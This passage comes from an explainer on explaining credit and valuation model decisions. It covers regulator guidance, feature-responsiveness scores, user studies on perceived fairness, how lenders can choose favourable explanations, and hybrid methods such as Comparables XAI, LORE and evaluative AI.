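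The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said in circulars from 2022 and 2023 that a lender can't excuse vague reasons by saying its algorithm is too complex to explain. It also said that ticking the nearest entry on a sample form isn't enough if that entry doesn't reflect the real reason. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so the current status of any circular is worth checking before relying on it. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it applies even if the circulars are withdrawn.

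### The UK regulator's guidance

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has gone further than most regulators in comparing technical methods. Its *Annexe 3*, part of guidance the ICO first published with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020, recommends surrogates mainly for diagnosing and improving models, and says they can help expose bias. Their weakness is that they have to be both simple enough for people to understand and complex enough to represent the original model. The annexe suggests using R² to measure how well a surrogate represents the original.

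It is more critical of LIME, because there is no agreed way to define the neighbourhood around an input. It says SHAP shows the features' relative influence on a single result more fully than any other post-hoc tool, but warns that the usual sampling assumes the features are independent.

For counterfactuals, the ICO advises developers to think about applicants before the model is finished and to include features that people can change. This is useful because no explanation method can find recourse in a model that uses only fixed features. The ICO also warns in the annexe that there may be so many possible counterfactuals that the chosen ones seem arbitrary, and that counterfactuals don't examine the inside of the model, where there may be hidden harmful combinations of features. It therefore recommends using them with other methods. The annexe has no entry for case-based explanation and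 mentions it only in passing, as a way of building prototypes into neural networks.

The CJEU and the ICO do not contradict each other, since the Court asked what one customer needs and the ICO was mostly advising organisations on how to understand their own systems. But the annexe predates most of the experiments on how people use explanations, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since rewritten the UK's rules on automated decisions.

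### Reasons that an applicant cannot use

Lenders often pick the reasons in their notices by taking the features with the largest LIME or SHAP weights. These reasons may not help someone get a different result. In the example from Greene and colleagues, the job applicant needed Python to get an interview, but SHAP ranked several other features higher, and changing those might not have led to an interview.

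In 2024 Seung Hyun Cheon, Berk Ustun and colleagues examined this practice on lending data in *Feature Responsiveness Scores* and found that it can mislead people. The notice may name features that wouldn't get the person the loan however they changed them. It may also give reasons to people who couldn't get the loan through any permitted change, and they might spend months on improvements that can't succeed.

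Their alternative is to rank each feature by its responsiveness score, the probability that a person gets the result they want by changing that feature. Someone first has to specify which changes are possible. Suppose the loan applicant can earn up to 5 more, pay off up to 4 of debt and wait one or two years, all in whole steps. The SHAP values in the table are the ones given earlier for the score.

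| Feature | Permitted values | Values that lead to a loan | Responsiveness | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 41 to 45 | none | 0% | −10 |
| Debt | 4 to 7 | 4 and 5 | 50% | +4 |
| Years in job | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 100% | −10 |

A notice based on SHAP would give income and time in the job as equally important reasons. The advice about income is useless to this applicant, because no raise within their reach is enough to get the loan. The notice would also leave out debt, because it counts in the applicant's favour compared with the reference applicant, even though paying off 3 would get the loan approved.

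Responsiveness scores for single features can miss combinations. If the applicant could pay off only 1 of debt and could not wait, all three features would have a responsiveness of 0%. But earning 5 more *and* paying off 1 would give a loan score of 45 − 14 − 10 = 21, enough for a loan. Responsiveness scores also treat every permitted value as equally likely unless the analyst decides otherwise. Like other advice, they can fail because of side effects or changes to the model.

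A bigger problem arises if lenders use responsiveness to decide which reasons to disclose at all. An applicant can't undo an old default, so it has a responsiveness of zero. But it may still be the main reason for the refusal, and the record of it may be wrong. Leaving it out would withhold the fact the applicant most needs to challenge the decision, and Regulation B does not allow a lender to omit a principal reason. A notice could instead give the actual reasons and mark those the applicant can act on.

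### Which explanations make a decision seem fair?

People are more likely to challenge a decision that seems unfair to them, so researchers have tested how explanations affect this judgement. In 2018 Reuben Binns and colleagues described invented decisions about people, such as a refused loan or a higher insurance premium, and explained them in one of four styles:

- influence, which is a kind of feature attribution
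- sensitivity, which is much like a counterfactual
- case-based, which describes a similar person from the training data
- demographic, which gives statistics about people in the same categories

Explanation style mattered mainly to participants who saw several styles. They tended to judge decisions with case-based explanations as less just. Among participants who saw only one style, differences between the scenarios obscured any effect. This is awkward for designers because a real applicant normally receives only one explanation. Some participants objected to judging a person by what others had done, a practice that case-based explanations make especially obvious.

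A year later Jonathan Dodge and colleagues tested the same four styles with 160 people, who judged predictions about whether defendants would reoffend. Some of the predictions would have been different if the defendant had been of another race. Sensitivity explanations exposed these best because they showed the effect of race directly. Case-based explanations again made the system seem less fair overall, while the styles that described the model's general behaviour could raise confidence in it. People's existing opinions about algorithms and about using race also affected their ratings.

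A good explanation can still get a low rating. If the similar people had mixed results, a case-based explanation shows how weak the evidence for the prediction was, so lower confidence is reasonable. An explanation style that made every decision seem fair would help the lender more than the applicant.

Avital Shulner-Tal and colleagues compared the four styles again in 2022 and added a fifth, a statement that somebody had audited the system. Explanations could make the system seem fairer, but people's judgement depended mainly on the outcome. In 2023, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues varied several safeguards separately in a loan experiment with 267 people. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the opportunity to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect.

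Together, these studies give little reason to choose one family of explanations over another to make decisions seem fair, and some reason to offer a proper appeal. They measured opinions about invented or simulated decisions. A better test of which family helps people challenge a decision would be to plant a real error, give people different explanations and count how many get it corrected.

### When the lender chooses the explanation

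A lender that expects a dispute has a reason to give explanations that are hard to challenge. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this situation from cooperative ones, such as developers looking for faults in their own model. People who share a goal can try several explanations and keep the most informative, but a provider whose interests conflict with the recipient's can keep whichever suits it best.

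A complex model usually has no single true reason for a decision, so the provider can choose among many admissible explanations without lying. Bordt and colleagues show how much freedom this gives the provider.

| What the provider chooses | Result of the choice |
|---|---|
| The method | Four methods gave the same person clearly different feature weights for the same prediction. |
| The counterfactual | Each person in a German credit data set had more than 100. |
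| The model | A linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP values could differ even where they agreed. |
| The reference data | In a constructed example, using everyone instead of one group moved almost all the weight from one feature to the other. |

The choice of model affects counterfactuals too. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one boosted-tree credit model also worked for a logistic regression that had reached the same decision. A lender that can choose among several equally accurate models therefore also chooses which counterfactuals its customers receive.

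In the loan example, the lender can truthfully cite income, debt or time in the job. The applicant might dispute the job's start date but can hardly dispute an income shown on a payslip, so a lender that wants to avoid a challenge would say that an income of 46 would have been enough. Providers can also deliberately produce explanations that hide a model's bias.

Bordt and colleagues considered whether an outside examiner could solve the problem. The examiner must be able to submit inputs to the model to check that the explanations relate to its decisions. But an examiner with that access can test the model for discrimination directly, so in the researchers' view the explanations become redundant. They conclude that anyone unwilling to give the provider this discretion should insist on readable models. They expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested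 this between parties with opposing interests.

The claim of redundancy is convincing for an examiner but much less so for an applicant. An audit might find that the lender treats young and old applicants alike, but the person with the wrongly recorded debt would still be without a loan. That person needs to know what information the lender used in their case, and few applicants will have an examiner working for them.

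Another problem with the argument is that it groups all post-hoc explanations together, although some are easier to check than others. If two methods give income different weights, there may be no fact that shows which is right, but each of the 100 counterfactuals is either true or false of the model. The danger with counterfactuals is that the lender can choose which ones to give, and a rule can limit that choice. It could require the lender to give the smallest sufficient change in *every* feature, or to let applicants enter changes themselves and see the result. For feature weights, a regulator could prescribe the method and the reference group instead of accepting several. These rules would reduce the lender's freedom but not remove it, because the lender would still choose the model.

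A more optimistic reply is that the parties' interests partly overlap. A lender earns money from people who become able to repay, and a lender that depends on returning customers loses them if its advice keeps failing. Bordt and colleagues also note that explanations can build trust when the provider expects a long relationship. This reply applies better to advice about the next application than to a complaint about the last one, because a successful challenge leaves the lender worse off.

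Customers might also pool their explanations and look for contradictions. In 2024 Robi Bhattacharjee and Ulrike von Luxburg proved that this can take an impractically large number of decisions and explanations, especially when the model uses many features. Each explanation may cover such a narrow range of cases that almost no two customers fall within the same one, which leaves almost nothing to compare.

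An authority that can demand the model itself does not face this obstacle. The CJEU's ruling helps because a company that claims secrecy must now show the protected information to an authority or a court. The authority or court can then compare the explanation with the procedure the company actually applied, which neither the applicant nor a group of customers can do. How much this protects people in practice depends on whether they complain and whether the authority has the staff and expertise to make the comparison.

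## What is gained by combining the three kinds?

Each kind of explanation has a weakness that another kind can make up for. A similar past case is real, but it usually differs from the new one in several ways at once, and the reader has to guess how much each difference matters. A surrogate gives a numerical estimate of how much each difference matters, but it can be wrong about the model. A counterfactual can be exactly true of the model but describe a person who doesn't exist.

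Property valuers often face the first of these problems. They start from the sale prices of similar houses, called comparables, and adjust each price for how that house differs from the one they are valuing. Zhang and colleagues turned this practice into Comparables XAI, a method that combines all three kinds of explanation.

### Changing a real house one step at a time

The simplest correction multiplies each difference by a fixed rate. In Zhang and colleagues' opening example, the valuer adds $135,000 for a larger living area and subtracts $60,000 for lower build quality. The total is +$75,000, but the paper prints +$65,000. The $135,000 is also doubtful, because 1,500 extra square feet at the stated rate of $70 per square foot would add only $105,000.

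A surrogate's fixed weights can give the wrong score where the model's output doesn't change evenly. In the loan store, Q has an income of 39, a debt of 8 and 2 years in the job, which gives a score of 23. The refused applicant has an income of 40 and 1 year in the job. If an officer adjusts Q's score for these differences with a surrogate's weights of 1 point per thousand of income and 5 points per year, the result is 23 + 1 − 5 = 19, but the applicant's score is 14. Comparables XAI instead uses the model's own output at each step from Q to the applicant. Raising Q's income to 40 gives 24, and reducing the time in the job to 1 year then gives 14.

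Zhang and colleagues illustrate such a trace with a house that sold for $600,000.

| Change to the house | Effect on price | Adjusted price |
|---|---|---|
| Living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet | −$76,800 | $523,200 |
| Condition from 3 to 4 | +$2,800 | $525,900 |
| Distance to downtown from 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +$44,800 | $570,700 |

The altered houses are counterfactuals, and the line that joins them is a surrogate made of straight segments. On each segment τ, the estimated price is

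w_τ · x + b_τ

where x contains the house's features, w_τ their weights on that segment and b_τ a constant that makes neighbouring segments meet. The software chooses the weights and the altered houses together, by minimising a weighted sum of five penalties.

| Criterion | What the software penalises |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Differences between the trace and the model's output |
| Sparsity | Changing many features in one step |
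| Disjointness | Changing the same feature more than once |
| Monotonicity | Reversals in the direction of a feature or the price |
| Evenness | Price steps of very different sizes |

The last four make the trace easier to read, but strengthening any of them made it less faithful. The example needs some caution, because the model's predictions for the two houses differ by $49,800, while the three steps add up to a fall of only $29,300. The last step also adds $44,800 for being about 80 metres closer to downtown, which a valuer would question.

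The software repeats this for several comparables and averages the adjusted prices, giving more weight to the more similar houses. It also displays the model's error on each one. In the example, the model's predictions for two comparables were 7.6% and 11.3% too low. In a preliminary study with 25 students, one participant who noticed this pattern raised their own estimates. Similar cases had also helped people in Chen and colleagues' experiment by exposing the system's mistakes.

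### Did the traces help?

In the main experiment, 330 people estimated house prices or salaries by giving a range they were 90% sure contained the true value. One group saw only the comparables. A second also saw a linear regression fitted to the comparables, a third also saw linear adjustments from LIME, and the fourth saw traces.

People with traces made smaller errors and gave narrower ranges than people in the other three groups. They also scored better on a measure that rewards both accuracy and narrowness. The regression and the linear adjustments were no better than the comparables alone, so adding a surrogate to real cases helped only when the surrogate followed the model more closely.

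Most of the benefit came from adding a second comparable. Errors fell when the number of comparables rose from one to two, stayed low at three and rose again at four. Ranges did not narrow significantly beyond two.

These results do not show that people understood the model better. The screen displayed an estimate calculated from the comparables, and in tests without people, the estimates from traces were the most accurate. Participants could have improved by copying a better number. One student in the preliminary study followed the displayed price, and another stopped opening the detailed steps after a few cases. Giving one group the estimates from traces without the steps would separate the effect of the estimates from the effect of the steps.

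Zhang and colleagues also interviewed five property professionals, who liked seeing one change at a time because it matched how they work. But one valuer objected that the houses in between have no market price, so basing each adjustment on the previous one may add uncertainty. Another was happy to use these houses as extra reference points when real comparables were scarce. Using them this way would be a mistake because their prices come from the model, so they aren't independent evidence that the model is right. The interface should clearly label them as hypothetical.

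### Building counterfactuals from real people

Some twin systems build counterfactuals by applying the difference between two stored cases to a new person's case. Mark Keane and Barry Smyth, who proposed this method in 2020, used only pairs with at most two differences, because longer lists of changes are hard to follow. Such pairs were rare in most of the data sets they examined, so the method reuses each pair for many new people.

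Copying the difference between P and Q to the refused applicant gives an income of 39 and 2 years in the job, at a distance of 0.25. The closest counterfactual, at a distance of 0.20, changes only the time in the job, so copying adds an unnecessary cut in income.

The advantage appears when the model behaves oddly, like the earlier variant that approved some applicants with less than a month in the job. A direct search finds that unsupported approval, but copying values from stored cases can't produce it, because no stored case has a value that low. Copied values can still form an unrealistic combination, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the job.

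### What "even if" adds

"Even with an income of 45, the applicant would have been refused" is a semi-factual. It is true of the loan model, which gives a score of 19 at that income. From this and the counterfactual about an income of 46, the applicant can tell almost exactly where the threshold lies. The semi-factual could also keep them from negotiating a raise of 5, which would not be enough to get the loan.

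A stored case can serve the same purpose. S was a stronger applicant and was still refused, so S's case is a semi-factual that really happened. A lender could use statements like these to make a refusal look inevitable, without ever mentioning that a second year in the job would reverse it.

Semi-factuals may be more useful than counterfactuals to people who get the decision they want. In 2023 Eoin Kenny and Weipeng Huang gave the example of a borrower who learns that the bank would accept the application even with half the down payment. In their user study, people who had been granted a loan found semi-factuals more useful.

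### Reading counterfactuals off a surrogate tree

LORE, which Riccardo Guidotti and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses one surrogate to provide both a reason for a decision and a set of counterfactual rules. It generates inputs near the original with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidates and keeps the best. The black box gives some of these inputs the same result as the original and others a different one. LORE then fits a small decision tree to the inputs and their results. The branch that contains the original input gives the reason for the decision. Branches with a different result give the counterfactual rules, and LORE selects those with the fewest conditions that the original input doesn't meet.

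For the refused applicant, the tree might contain these three branches:

- under 1.9 years in the job and an income below 46: refuse
- under 1.9 years in the job and an income of 46 or more: approve
- at least 1.9 years in the job: approve

The figure is 1.9 because trees usually split halfway between two sampled values, here 1.8 and 2. An applicant who followed the third rule exactly would apply after 1.9 years and be refused again. The second rule can fail too, because it leaves out debt.

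A counterfactual taken from a surrogate therefore lacks the guarantee that a direct search provides. The software can restore that guarantee with little computation. It enters the proposed change into the lender's model, finds that 1.9 years is not enough and tries slightly larger values. The applicant then gets a short reason from the tree and a figure confirmed using the lender's model.

### Combining views of the data and the model

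*EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) tested whether combining explanations helps people improve a model. Seventy healthcare professionals had 15 minutes to raise the accuracy of a system that predicts diabetes. They could remove features, exclude patients with extreme values or have software correct faults in the training data, and then retrain the model. One group saw summaries of the data and its quality, another saw SHAP-based feature importance and rules from a surrogate, and the third saw both.

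The group with the combined view achieved significantly higher accuracy than either other group, and 16 of its 18 members improved the model. The paper reports that 59.25% of the data group and 40% of the model group improved it, but these percentages fit the stated group sizes only if the two are swapped. The difference in accuracy between the data and model groups was not significant, so the experiment doesn't show which view is better alone.

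The combined view also made the task feel more demanding. Scores for trust and understanding were about the same in all three groups, which Bhattacharya and colleagues take as a sign that the extra demand did no harm. Another possible explanation is that some people found the combined view too demanding and gave up, leaving a more persistent group. Of 92 recruits, 22 were excluded because they had not finished the tasks or the questions. If the recruits were split evenly at first, the combined group lost about 13 people and the others about 4 and 6.

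This is the experiment on improving a medical model that Kenny and colleagues later repeated with language models. Its results support combining explanations when developers and domain experts are looking for faults in a system. The experiment included neither counterfactuals nor individual similar cases, so it provides little evidence about the loan officer's task.

### Evidence for and against each option

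The combinations described so far all explain a single output. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes that decision-support systems should often make no recommendation. It compares a friend who always tells you what to do and then defends the answer with one who asks what you are considering and points out reasons for and against it. Most explanation methods resemble the first friend. Even a counterfactual explains only why the system did not choose another option, not what might make that option right.

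In Miller's example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could belong to any of seven categories. The system narrows these down to three, and the doctor chooses which to explore. The lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding are evidence for one type of cancer, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour are evidence against it. Feature weights and similar cases can both supply such evidence. Miller recommends the approach for important decisions that people make fairly rarely and have time to think about.

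Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, put numbers on the evidence with a measure called the weight of evidence:

weight = log [ P(feature value | option) / P(feature value | other options) ]

Suppose 30% of a lender's defaulters had under 2 years in the job, compared with 10% of those who repaid. Having under 2 years in the job then has a weight of log 3 = 1.10 in favour of default. If 20% of defaulters and 40% of repayers had a debt between 5 and 10, a debt of 8 has a weight of log ½ = −0.69. If the two features are independent within each group, the weights add up to 0.41, which multiplies the odds of default by 1.5. But if 10% of all borrowers default, an applicant with both features has a risk of only about 14%. The officer needs to see the 10% starting figure as well, or the evidence will look more alarming than it is.

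Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether houses had a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong on half of the 12 houses.

| | Recommendation and its evidence | The same evidence, recommendation hidden | Evidence for all three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Overreliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Underreliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
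| Minutes taken | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Showing evidence for every option gave the best error score and took no longer, but much of its advantage depends on how often the model was wrong. By the earlier formula for team accuracy, if a yes-or-no system had the same rates of reliance and was right more than about 76% of the time, recommendations would work better than evidence. Evidence can also mislead as badly as a recommendation. For one expensive house, all the evidence pointed to a medium price, and in a follow-up study everyone who saw that evidence chose medium.

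Other tests have been less favourable. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in decisions. Participants had to ask for the evidence, and they made little use of it.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked at the kinds of error people make. They had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with help from a simulated system that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between groups with recommendations, with evidence only or with no help. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they answered "yes". Benk and Miller measured this with

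c = −½ × [ Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate) ]

where Z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A positive c means that a person leans towards "no". Someone who detects half the real themes and wrongly reports one in 10% of the other sets has a c of 0.64. Recommendations lowered c by 0.19, and by 0.34 when they came with an explanation. Evidence without a recommendation made no significant difference.

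Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias, but it isn't necessarily harmful. Unaided participants leaned strongly towards "no", so recommendations moved them closer to neutral. Whether that is good depends on which kind of error is worse. Loan officers could be equally accurate with two displays but refuse different numbers of good applicants and approve different numbers of bad loans.

### When is a second explanation worth reading?

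Showing evidence for every option did not measurably slow decisions in Le and colleagues' study, but Benk and Miller's participants took 48.5 seconds per decision with it and 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) accepts the extra effort where experts are accountable for serious decisions and have time to explore. A loan officer with dozens of routine applications a day might reasonably consult the full evidence only for borderline ones.

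Adding more material does not reliably improve decisions either. Some of the students who tried the traces found them overwhelming, and adding a fourth comparable made estimates worse. In Hase and Bansal's prediction tests, showing four kinds of explanation together was not clearly better than showing one.

A second explanation is most likely to be worth reading if it can reveal an error in the first. The model's record on similar applicants can reveal an error in a recommendation, but SHAP values shown next to LIME weights mostly give the officer two lists to reconcile. Software can also do some of the combining beforehand, for example by checking a surrogate's rule against the model and displaying only the corrected figure.

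One participant in a follow-up to the *EXMOS* experiment suggested starting with a simple summary and letting people open the details. Comparables XAI already shows its steps only when the user clicks a button. But people often don't open such details, so anything that might change the decision, such as two similar borrowers who defaulted after the model approved them, should appear on the first screen.
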